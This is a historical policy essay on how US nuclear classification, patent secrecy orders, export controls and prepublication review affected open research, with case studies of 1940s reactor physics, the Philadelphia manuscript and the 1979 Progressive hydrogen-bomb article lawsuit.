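# Effects of Nuclear Secrecy and Cryptography Controls on Open Academic Research

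## How governments restrict research and how that can harm a field

Most scientists do open research, meaning they publish their methods and results and discuss them with anyone, including foreigners. Since 1945, governments, mainly the US government, have restricted some research on security grounds in nuclear physics, fusion, isotope separation (sorting heavier from lighter atoms of one element, a step towards making bomb-grade uranium) and cryptography (the study of codes). People still dispute how much this harmed those fields and how much information it kept from adversaries. Proposals to restrict machine learning research have revived both questions.

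Before 1940 the United States restricted almost no scientific information, apart from a small amount that the armed services produced themselves, according to Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of a guide for officials who classify nuclear information. In early 1940 a few American physicists began to withhold their results on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, for fear of helping Nazi Germany build a bomb. Many more scientists worked on secret projects during the war and got used to secrecy. After the war the government funded far more defence research than it had before, and kept much of it secret.

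### Five legal instruments

Classification is a government decision that information is secret and may go only to people with a security clearance. Declassification reverses it. The main rules are in the White House's 2009 *Executive Order 13526*, which sets three levels of secrecy. According to The IT Law Wiki, the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The government must also own, produce or control the information. Classification therefore binds federal employees, contractors and university scientists on classified grants. They may discuss the work with colleagues who have both a clearance and a "need to know". A scientist with no clearance and no federal money can usually study the same question and publish the answer.

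Nuclear information is the exception because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes a category of it, called Restricted Data, secret by law. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) describes the category as covering the production of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to generate energy. On the born-secret reading of the Act, such information is secret as soon as anyone has the idea, without any decision by an official, so the Act binds an unfunded physicist as much as a weapons designer. Researchers can work openly only with the information in this category that the government has declassified.

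A secrecy order from the US patent office withholds a patent and requires the applicant to keep the invention secret. The Commissioner for Patents must issue one when the head of a defence agency gives notice that disclosure would harm national security. According to the office's manual, USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, the order covers the invention in any form, so the applicant cannot describe it in a journal article either. One type of order still allows patent filings in certain allied countries, another lets the applicant handle the invention like any other classified material, and the strictest forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent. Under the US Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, deliberate disclosure is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

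A secrecy order lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. The patent applicant may also ask for a permit to disclose, petition to have the order lifted, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Few applicants seem to contest their orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, while USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates about five petitions a year to lift one. Secrecy orders do not apply to researchers who publish without seeking a patent.

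Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad, regardless of who paid for the work. US law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge, says in its guidance *Deemed exports* that this rule does not cover permanent residents or naturalised citizens. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, lists reading specifications, conversation and hands-on training as ways of sharing technology, all of which are ordinary in a laboratory.

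Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* states that most university work involves no deemed export, because the exclusions are wide. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the controls generally do not cover information published without restriction, results of fundamental research intended for publication, or the content of a catalogue course. Encryption software has separate rules. The exclusion for fundamental research covers the results but does not automatically cover the information or technology used to produce them. A foreign student may be free to co-author a paper even though the laboratory needs a licence to show her the manual for a controlled machine.

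In prepublication review, an authority checks a paper before the researcher publishes it. When review is mandatory, it is usually a condition of a government job or contract. For other researchers it may be voluntary, and Fischer and colleagues note that American officials have introduced screening for cryptography and biotechnology. In voluntary review, the researcher submits a draft and officials may recommend cutting parts of it or not publishing it at all, but the researcher is free to ignore them.

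A binding review can also bring research under export controls. The export rules exclude research that is "intended to be published", and research qualifies only if the researchers are free to publish it. If a university group gives a sponsor the right to refuse publication, its research loses the exclusion until that restriction ends, and its foreign members may then need licences. The exclusion still applies if the sponsor only delays publication briefly to protect a patent or checks that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own trade secrets.

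### The exemption of 1985 and its loophole

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that Soviet weapons designers were relying on American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

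President Reagan drew on that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed on 21 September 1985. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), as the directive is titled, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, excluding proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the agency must use classification, and it must decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant. Under this policy, known as the fundamental research exemption, unclassified basic research meant for publication is free of security controls. The exemption pushes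 agencies to either classify a project or leave it unrestricted.

The final sentence of the directive forbids any other restriction on such research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called those words a loophole. The memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies kept their power to control unclassified information wherever a statute granted it, and did not mention openness. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a piece in *Physics Today*, by contrast called the directive a milestone, but said its value would have to be shown in practice.

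The critics had a point, because born-secret law, secrecy orders and export controls all rest on statutes, and the directive left all three in place. It did stop agencies from adding their own restrictions to unclassified grants, but the practice later returned. After the attacks of September 2001, researchers complained of new limits on unclassified work for the Pentagon, and in 2008 an under secretary of defence had to order the department to stop (Aftergood, 2008, *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*). One of his successors, Ashton Carter, issued a nearly identical memorandum, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

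Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the policy framework "has largely persisted", and that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had judged its principles still valid in 2024. The newer rules mostly restrict research partners rather than information. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the National Science Foundation moved from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) would deny "high-risk entities" money for fundamental research. In it, the administration also promises to roll back over-classification.

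### How a restriction can harm a field

The most obvious loss from restricting research is follow-on work, meaning later research or invention that builds on an earlier result, because researchers and inventors cannot build on results they have never seen. Quist gives an example of the benefits of openness. In 1946 the United States released its wartime research on microwave electronics and computing, and a Pentagon panel later credited the release with significantly increasing the American lead in both fields.

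Restrictions can also hold back work in fields they were not aimed at, a loss called a spillover cost. Physics research produced X-rays, which doctors later used to treat cancer. A censor in the 1890s could hardly have foreseen that keeping X-rays secret would hold back oncology. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, conceded to senators in 1946 that scientists do better work when they know more about related fields, but he thought military security mattered more.

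Secrecy also leads researchers to duplicate work. An outside group repeats an experiment because it does not know that a classified laboratory has already done it, instead of working on a new problem. Duplication happens within classified research too. In open laboratories, a few well-connected colleagues tend to bring in news from outside and pass it on in conversation. Quist reports that studies found no such people in classified laboratories, where information moved mostly through written reports, perhaps because the need-to-know rule kept even cleared colleagues from talking freely.

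Secrecy can also leave errors uncorrected, and Quist thinks this may be among its most harmful consequences. Any expert in the world can check a published paper, but a classified report may have only a handful of readers, perhaps none of them expert enough to review it rigorously. Those who do understand a secret project often have a stake in it. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy, deciding in secret, chose an inferior gun-control system for its warships, and it suffered for that choice at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

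Secrecy and export controls can also make it harder to recruit and train scientists. Scientists work partly for the respect of their peers, which is hard to earn with results that peers cannot read. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, admitted in 1949 that its projects had trouble finding staff while scientists believed that joining meant never publishing. A 1970 Defense Department report found that laboratories doing highly classified work found it increasingly hard to recruit the most able people. Export controls affect training more than publication. Fischer and colleagues expect broad controls on AI to keep foreign students out of some university projects, and the Congressional Research Service warns that research security rules may discourage foreign-born talent from coming to the United States. More than a fifth of the American science and engineering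 workforce is foreign born.

When researchers do not come to a country that restricts their work, they work elsewhere, and a field can move abroad as a result. A national restriction applies only within the country, so its effect depends on how much of the field is there. By one estimate that Quist cites, about a quarter of the world's most important scientific and technical information came from outside the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, and about 63 per cent in 1980. An American rule that could once have held back most of a field would by then have held back only the smaller, American part.

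Most of this evidence is testimony. Quist collects the judgements of scientists, officials and committees who were well placed to see the effects of secrecy, though many also had good reason to dislike it. Their view that secrecy harms research is hard to reconcile with the wartime bomb project, which classified nearly everything, kept its divisions apart and still succeeded. Quist attributes this to the project employing most of the world's experts, so that the people best able to use the information largely had it. This suggests that the harm depends heavily on how many of a field's capable people a restriction excludes.

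### What secrecy buys

The main argument for secrecy is that it delays rivals. Classification rarely keeps a competent rival from eventually discovering a fact of nature, but it can make the rival spend time and money doing so. Secrecy is meant to make rivals duplicate work, but it wastes effort when researchers at home have to do the same.

Secrecy probably does not delay basic discoveries in a busy field for long. Within weeks of one another in March and April 1939, groups in the United States, France and the Soviet Union each measured how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, which determines whether a chain reaction can run. All three concluded that it could. Quist estimates that if German scientists had kept the discovery of fission secret, others would have made it within a few months.

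The best example in favour of secrecy is a measurement withheld during the same period. Early reactors needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. German scientists measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, got it wrong, and gave up on graphite. American scientists got it right, built their first reactors with graphite, and did not publish the measurement. The Germans never learned of their mistake during the war. Secrecy achieved little in the earlier case, where several groups were about to reach the same answer, but perhaps a great deal in this one, where a rival had made a mistake and needed only a correction. This difference may hold in other cases too.

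Whether secrecy helps a country also depends on how soon it expects to need the advantage. In 1945 the Tolman Committee, which advised on what to declassify from the bomb project, saw good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years. Openness may also not be mutual. After a conference with Soviet scientists in 1955, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that it is hard to stay ahead of someone who learns everything you know and tells you nothing.

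### The counterfactual problem

Quist believes that with the right figure for carbon, the German project would probably have been "much different and more successful". He may well be right, but nobody can check. The same problem affects every estimate of how much harm or good secrecy did. For example, nobody can confirm that classification set a field back ten years, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without it.

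The usual way to estimate a restriction's effect is by comparison, but each kind of comparison has its own flaw. Comparing a field before and after a restriction is difficult because governments tend to restrict research when they are also spending heavily on it, or when a war has just ended. Comparisons between countries have to account for other differences. A panel in 1987 blamed Soviet secrecy for duplicated work and the slow spread of ideas, but Soviet science differed from American science in many other ways. A third method is to compare secret fields with open ones. A research manager at an American weapons laboratory saw "far more progress" in the open fields, but officials do not choose at random what to classify, and a secret field looks stagnant from outside whether or not it is.

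Budgets do not measure all the effects of secrecy on research. The American government and its contractors spent about $5.2 billion in fiscal 2000 on protecting classified information, including guards, clearances and storage. Quist lists the cost of duplicated research among several that are "not well quantified", and no account records the discoveries that secrecy prevented.

How much a case reveals about the effects of restrictions depends on what it can be compared with. The better comparisons come from cases where governments treated similar work differently. For example, they opened one branch of fusion research in 1958 but kept the other secret until the 1990s.

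## The Atomic Energy Act and reactor physics, 1945 to 1955

Physicists started nuclear secrecy themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried for years about a chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes a nucleus releases more neutrons to strike others. He suggested to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that the field might have to stop publishing. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In February 1939, soon after news of fission reached America, Szilard made the same suggestion in a letter to the physicist Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

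By April Szilard and his friends had a workable scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Fermi reluctantly agreed, and leading British physicists promised support. Joliot's group did not join. They doubted everyone would keep to the pact, and if a competitor published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought papers passing between four countries would reach Germany anyway.

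A second attempt succeeded in 1940. That April, as Quist describes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, an admiral suggested the physicists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to read fission papers before publication and send the sensitive ones only to a limited circle of researchers. Journals would print them later under their original dates. Physicists held back the measurement on carbon and a paper by L. A. Turner of Princeton on how to make plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb, by bombarding uranium with neutrons.

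The censorship had gaps. Shortly after Turner withheld his paper, a journal published a Berkeley group's discovery of neptunium. The discovery pointed toward plutonium, and the British embassy protested its publication. Withholding papers also left a clue for a Soviet physicist, who noticed how few nuclear papers American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

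Civilian scientists also introduced compartmentalisation, the rule that each person learns only what a task requires. They adopted it in 1940, partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that the rule had delayed the bomb. Because American scientists could not compare notes, he said, they failed to see in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, to make a weapon. They learned this in the middle of 1941 from British scientists, who worked under no such rule. Szilard hated the rules and could not prove his claim, but Quist also thinks that secretiveness by Breit and by the chairman of the government's uranium committee probably delayed the American effort significantly.

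### The Smyth Report and the two Acts

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released the Smyth Report, a general history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It gave physicists and journalists an account of the project and showed the project's scientists how much they could safely say. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* sets out the rules that Smyth and a colleague, Richard Tolman, had written for what the report could include. Each fact had to be useful to readers, and competent scientists had to know it already or be able to deduce it. A fact that bore on making bombs could still appear if fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

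Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have restricted technical information but left basic science free. One witness told the Senate that the two ran together "in indescribable confusion", and Congress could not find a workable way to separate them. News of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 strengthened the case in Congress for tight control.

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, defined Restricted Data to include "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on making fissionable material and getting power from it. Reactors make plutonium and can generate electricity, so nearly everything about them fell under the definition. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". One of its directors of classification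 found this hard to conclude, because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The Act also barred exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy and ended American cooperation with Britain, a partner in the wartime project.

In practice the Commission left a good deal of physics open. From 1948 its laboratory directors could release reports in listed "unclassified fields" without sending them to the declassification office. More than half of the technical papers the laboratories published in 1949 came out this way. By 1950 the Commission's stated policy was that basic science should be free unless it related directly to weapons.

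The larger change came in August 1954, when Congress replaced the Act in what the Atomic Energy Commission called the first complete revision of its charter. This followed President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, which proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both contribute fissionable material to a programme for peaceful atomic energy. Eisenhower also wanted to share industrial reactor technology with friendly countries.

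The 1954 Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, adding only weapon design, and the information remained "born secret". But the Commission could now declassify anything that posed no "undue risk", a test that left more room for judgement, and it had to continue reviewing the information it held. Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information. From April 1955 companies could obtain permits to see Restricted Data for civilian purposes. Congress had assumed in 1946 that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build bombs, but in 1954 it accepted that risk and relied on safeguards, which were checks that nobody diverted reactor materials to weapons.

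### The Philadelphia manuscript

In the autumn of 1945, five faculty members and four graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out how the atomic bomb worked, using the Smyth Report and fission papers that journals had published before wartime censorship began. These nine scientists had spent the war on radar and had no connection with the bomb project, so they had no legal duty to keep its secrets. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes what happened when they tried to publish their seminar notes as a book.

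Smyth had mentioned only one way to set off a bomb, by firing one piece of fissile material into another. The Pennsylvania group's eleventh chapter added a second, in which a symmetrical implosion squeezes the core until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb had worked this way. Implosion was still classified, and officials treated even the word as taboo.

After their publisher's reviewers recommended cuts, the authors held a press conference to protest censorship. They then sent the manuscript to the War Department and asked it to confirm that they could publish. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recognized that if officials marked the offending passages, they would reveal which of the authors' guesses were right. He urged the department to state that the work had nothing to do with the project and to make no other comment. General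 Groves insisted that the authors remove the section on bomb design.

The officer who carried this message accused the group of having seen secret reports. Its leader, William Stephens, answered that their figure for plutonium production came from the *New York Times* and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. The group agreed to the cut, but the new Act then took effect, and nobody knew whether "all data" included what private citizens had worked out. The Commission wanted to recover 30 or 40 copies of the original draft, and an FBI agent suggested that Stephens list the recipients from memory. The book finally appeared in late 1948 without the section, and almost nobody noticed it. One of the former students had to answer for his part in the book at a security clearance hearing.

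The manuscript showed that outsiders could reach the idea of implosion without access to secrets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Hans Bethe also thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb was no real secret. The United States did not declassify implosion until 1951, after the Soviet Union had mastered it. Still, a country that knew the idea had most of the work left to do. The wartime project had needed a large scientific effort to make implosion work, and the Pennsylvania group had done none of that.

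The authors lost more than two years, and their material became outdated. Any wider effect is hard to see. Wellerstein finds no significant challenge of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s and thinks few people dared to attempt one. That may be right, though few academics may have wanted to write about bomb design anyway. In 1979, a magazine refused to cooperate, and the government took it to court.

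### Reactors, isotopes and cross sections

Many more academics wanted to work on reactors. A reactor arranges uranium and a moderator so that a chain reaction runs at a steady rate. Its designer needs to know cross sections, which measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron of a given energy or be split by it. The United States had published the fission cross section of uranium-235 at a single neutron energy and kept the rest secret. In early 1950 most features of every kind of reactor were also secret.

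Officials worried mainly about plutonium. A reactor makes roughly one gram of it a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-kilowatt research reactor running continuously would make less than 40 grams a year, and a bomb takes kilograms. But officials feared that the physics of small reactors, especially cross sections, would help foreigners design large ones.

The controls also reached biology and medicine. In August 1946 the Manhattan Project began selling radioisotopes, radioactive forms of ordinary elements, from its reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Biologists use them as tracers, for instance by feeding an organism radioactive phosphorus and following where it goes. American institutions could buy them, but foreign ones could not until the autumn of 1947, as Creager (2009) recounts in *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*. By mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests,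 73 of them for medical research or treatment. None of the isotopes the Commission proposed to export could directly help anyone build a weapon.

The embargo on radioisotopes did fairly clear spillover harm to biology, because for about a year American biologists could buy them and European biologists could not. British biologists made do with tiny amounts from a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) at Cambridge. An American working in Copenhagen reported that he had heard no important paper on the biological uses of radioisotopes at two international congresses. Europe was also recovering from a war, so the embargo cannot account for the whole difference, and nobody seems to have counted the experiments that biologists gave up.

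The dispute continued after exports began. On 28 April 1949 the Commission shipped one millicurie of iron-59, a tiny quantity, to a Norwegian defence laboratory that wanted to study how iron moves through hot steel. The Commission's shipping records list the export, and the controversy came afterwards, although according to at least one later history, critics blocked the shipment. According to Physics Today's *Radioactive Isotopes*, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper argued that the iron could help Norway develop jet engines and called it a "potential imperilment to our national security". Norway was an American ally and a founding member of NATO.

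Hickenlooper also argued that isotopes were a form of "atomic energy", so the ban on exchanging industrial information covered them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, replied that under the Act's definition coal, oil and people were atomic energy too. The congressional committee rejected Hickenlooper's interpretation. In 1951 the Commission widened its export list from 26 isotopes to 99 and allowed industrial uses. By then it had lost customers. Within a year of starting their own exports, the British were shipping more isotopes abroad than Oak Ridge, and Creager blames the American restrictions.

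Norway meanwhile built a reactor. In Britain during the war, the astrophysicist Gunnar Randers had seen Joliot's secret patents on heavy-water reactors. In 1946 he and the engineer Odd Dahl toured the United States and questioned Fermi and other veterans of the bomb project whom they could reach through old friendships. French colleagues gave them design information in exchange for heavy water, an excellent moderator that Norway produced as a by-product of making fertiliser.

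By early 1950 the reactor was nearly finished but had no fuel, because Norwegian ore was too poor and no government would trade uranium for heavy water. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers then offered ten tons of uranium oxide that his country had bought before the war and hidden from the Germans. The joint reactor started up at Kjeller, near Oslo, in July 1951. American secrecy about designs may have delayed the Norwegians somewhat, but the uranium shortage delayed them more visibly.

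At Kjeller, the Yugoslav physicist Dragoslav Popovic measured how uranium-235's fission cross section changes with neutron energy, which the Americans were still keeping secret. His uranium sample, which Dutch physicists had enriched in a calutron (a magnetic separator), contained 1.6 milligrams of uranium-235. He compared how often the uranium split with how often boron-10 absorbed neutrons. Boron's absorption falls smoothly as neutrons get faster, so a bump in the ratio had to come from the uranium, and Popovic found one at about 0.28 electronvolts. A Dutch colleague later recalled that the Americans were dismayed when Popovic presented the result in Michigan in 1954. French physicists soon obtained results that agreed with his.

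### Why the United States declassified

Dutch and Norwegian scientists came to believe they had forced the Americans to open their files. A Dutch physicist at Kjeller later wrote that Popovic's publication had "undoubtedly contributed" to the release of cross sections.

American, British and Canadian officials had already accepted part of this reasoning. The three countries held six conferences between 1947 and 1953 to agree on what to release. At the second, in September 1948, the officials noted that any competent enemy could discover a scientific fact by his own effort. Once he had it, they wrote, further secrecy only slowed the science of "those who practice it and their friends".

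The small reactors did influence some declassification decisions. At the conference of February 1950, officials complained that the French and Norwegian projects had created "an international problem". They expected the problem to disappear almost entirely if they released the design of CP-3, an American heavy-water reactor completed in 1944, and they decided to declassify low-power research reactors. Physics Today (1951) reported that the three governments agreed late in 1950 to publish data on such reactors, including nuclear properties of uranium. The Commission also declassified several items especially for a reactor conference that Kjeller hosted for eighteen countries in August 1953.

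The timing of the larger releases suggests another cause. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, six months before the conference that opened up information on small reactors. Officials wrote there that secrecy should preserve the greatest possible military lead over Russia, and that other countries were too far behind to be a threat. They stopped treating milligram quantities of fissionable material as sensitive because the Russians had probably separated that much already. In April 1953, before Popovic's uranium existed, American delegates proposed releasing a large body of reactor data. Atoms for Peace then supplied the political decision, and the new Act supplied the looser legal test.

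The Soviet bomb and Atoms for Peace therefore explain the large releases better than anything at Kjeller does, though the small countries probably affected which items came out and when. The Dutch and Norwegian scientists were partly right that rediscovery abroad led to releases, since the Soviet bomb was itself a rediscovery, although spies had helped with it. They were mistaken in thinking that a rediscovery by a small friendly country had as much effect as one by the main rival.

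The secrecy about cross sections should have ended earlier, according to the officials' own argument of 1948. The Soviet Union was running a plutonium reactor by 1949 and almost certainly had the figures it needed, so the secrecy can't have kept much from the main adversary over the next four years or so. It could still slow smaller countries, a reasonable aim for anyone worried about the spread of bombs, but Popovic needed only a tiny amount of uranium and a research reactor to get around it.

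### Losses, delays and public money

Most of the reactor physics that the United States withheld became public within about fifteen years. Quist cites a later Department of Energy statement that the government had declassified all basic science related to atomic energy by 1953 and everything about civilian nuclear power by 1959. The 1953 date seems too early, since Popovic's cross section was still secret at the end of that year, though officials may not have counted it as basic science.

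The release of reactor technology came in bulk. Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might interest companies. They declassified 10,916 and moved another 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy. Much of the declassified material must have been safe to publish before 1955, though the reviewers also applied looser rules than their predecessors. Until then, private firms had seen reactor data mainly through defence work or through a few study teams that the Commission began to admit in 1951. Earlier access might have brought nuclear power sooner, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

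Some losses were permanent. Physicists in several countries spent years repeating measurements the Americans had already made. The scientists who made them first could not claim credit, and the Commission published its reactor data without naming them, though it hoped to do so in later releases. Britain and Canada kept much of the isotope trade.

The Commission also kept some documents secret for reasons unrelated to protecting reactors or bombs. In 1947 and 1948 Commission officials kept reports of radiation experiments on people classified because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment. In the late 1950s the Commission waited six months to release documents it was ready to declassify, so that a double agent who had worked at Kjeller could pass them to Soviet intelligence as genuine secrets.

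According to Quist, officials later concluded that some declassifications between 1955 and 1978 had gone too far and had helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to control some of the declassified information again. The restrictions of the early 1950s may therefore have slowed the spread of weapons somewhat, though they did not stop a small research reactor.

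Any estimate of the damage must also account for government spending. The government paid for the reactors that turned radioisotopes from a scarce product of cyclotrons into something a hospital could order. The Commission also funded postdoctoral fellowships in physics and biomedicine, although from 1949 Congress required an FBI clearance for every applicant. Martin, Naylor and Staley (2023), in *Secret Science*, suggest that secret research in the twentieth century probably rivalled every other major sector of science, measured by hours worked instead of papers. They add that it is hard to document.

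Besides funding research, the government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country under the 1946 Act, so an American university could not have fuelled a reactor without its help. Most American reactor physics would therefore have taken place in the Commission's laboratories even if the Commission had published everything.

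## The Progressive case and the reach of born-secret law

By the 1970s civilian reactor physics was open, but the design of nuclear weapons was still Restricted Data. Under the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, this included any weapon design that an outsider worked out independently. A court first considered that reading in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a left-wing political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin.

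The magazine had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses, for an article on nuclear secrecy. He spent about six months reading encyclopedias, interviewing scientists and officials, and taking tours of weapons plants arranged by the Department of Energy, a successor to the Atomic Energy Commission. From this he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, a retrospective on the case, Morland (1999) called bomb secrets a "hoax" that kept the public out of decisions about weapons. He and his editors knew the article might bring a lawsuit and were willing to provoke one.

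Four physicists who reviewed the draft later wrote a history of the dispute, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). According to the book, another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print the article and then passed the copy to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the article to the Department and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts, about a fifth of the text. The editors refused, and on 8 March 1979 the government sued.

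### How public facts could become secret

The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were public, but argued that nobody had put them together in print before. According to the judge's summary in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the government claimed the power to censor public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the United States. On this theory, a writer could lawfully own and quote each of his sources and still break the law by combining them.

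Judge Robert Warren said Morland's article contained ideas that he could not find in public sources. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant ones and guess correctly. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industry and a team of good scientists, but he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from some "blind alleys".

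The weapons physicists Ray Kidder, of the Livermore laboratory, and Hans Bethe, who supported the government, argued about the same question by letter. Kidder believed that any competent foreign group would find the relevant articles and deduce the secret once it compared them. Bethe answered that their actual disagreement was about whether to consider the articles "independently, or collected together". He thought that getting from the public sources to Morland's account took "extensive analysis and creativity".

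The evidence mostly favours Kidder. Morland had little training and succeeded within months, although government experts suspected that someone with access to secrets had guided him. A Livermore classification officer had predicted in 1977 that the ideas would be "widely recognized and discussed publicly in a few years". The four reviewers found a couple of ideas in the draft that were new to them, but none had ever tried to work out how such a bomb might function. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked Warren to appoint independent experts to settle the matter. He declined because he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions.

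### The injunction and the dismissal

On 9 March Warren temporarily barred publication, saying he would want to think hard before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. On 26 March he offered the two sides mediation, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until a final judgment. He cited a "disparity of risk", reasoning that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that publication might help to bring about.

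The defence then learned that the government had already released much of what it was trying to protect. A researcher for the ACLU found a 1956 weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had sat for several years after officials declassified it by mistake. Gerald Marsh, one of the four physicists, swore that it contained everything accurate in Morland's article and much more. Government lawyers disputed this, but they admitted that a second report, also declassified by mistake, revealed all three ideas they called the essential secret.

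In June, Warren nevertheless refused to lift the injunction, reasoning that a mistaken declassification did not put a report in the public domain. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, his opinion was secret, and the defendants could not get permission to read it.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Department classified. Hansen also wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator, without having seen Morland's article. The Department classified the letter and obtained a court order against a student newspaper that planned to print it. A newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September, and the government withdrew its suit against The Progressive the next day.

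The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no higher court ruled on the born-secret reading. *The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in November. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, told The Harvard Crimson that the case had already cost the magazine $150,000.

The government had predicted that publication would spread hydrogen bombs. Morland later pointed out that 24 years after the case, the same five countries were still the only acknowledged owners. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who at first told him that millions would suffer, came to think that publication had helped by making weapons design less glamorous. Morland's point is weak evidence that the article was harmless, since a country also needs materials, money and a reason to build the bomb, and North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017. But it is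 evidence against the claim that the harm would be immediate.

### Physicists outside the weapons programme

The four reviewers, Alexander DeVolpi, Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford, worked at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The Department of Energy funded Argonne, but the laboratory did not design weapons. None of them had seen secret information about hydrogen bombs when they read Morland's draft, so they assumed they could discuss it freely.

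Postol wrote an affidavit for the magazine, showing how a physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from textbooks and an encyclopedia diagram. The government would not let him file it publicly, so he split it in two and submitted the second part under seal. Censors removed his conclusions and the page numbers of the books he cited from the public version of that part, but they left the same page numbers in an identical list attached to the first part, which showed readers where to look. Government lawyers complained that he had used "innocent references" in a way that revealed secrets.

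The physicists also noticed that readers of Morland's article could not have known whether he was right until senior officials swore in public affidavits that he was. Postol, Marsh and colleagues wrote a letter to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, saying that the government had released classified information through the affidavits and asking Congress to investigate. Glenn's staff sent the letter to the Department for comment, and the Department classified it. Seven newspapers, several of them student papers, published it despite threats of prison sentences and $10,000 fines.

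Their complaint was sound, because the government admitted in a sealed memorandum that its lawsuit had confirmed the article was "essentially correct". Norris Bradbury had warned in 1946 that officials would likewise confirm the accuracy of the Pennsylvania manuscript if they marked its sensitive passages.

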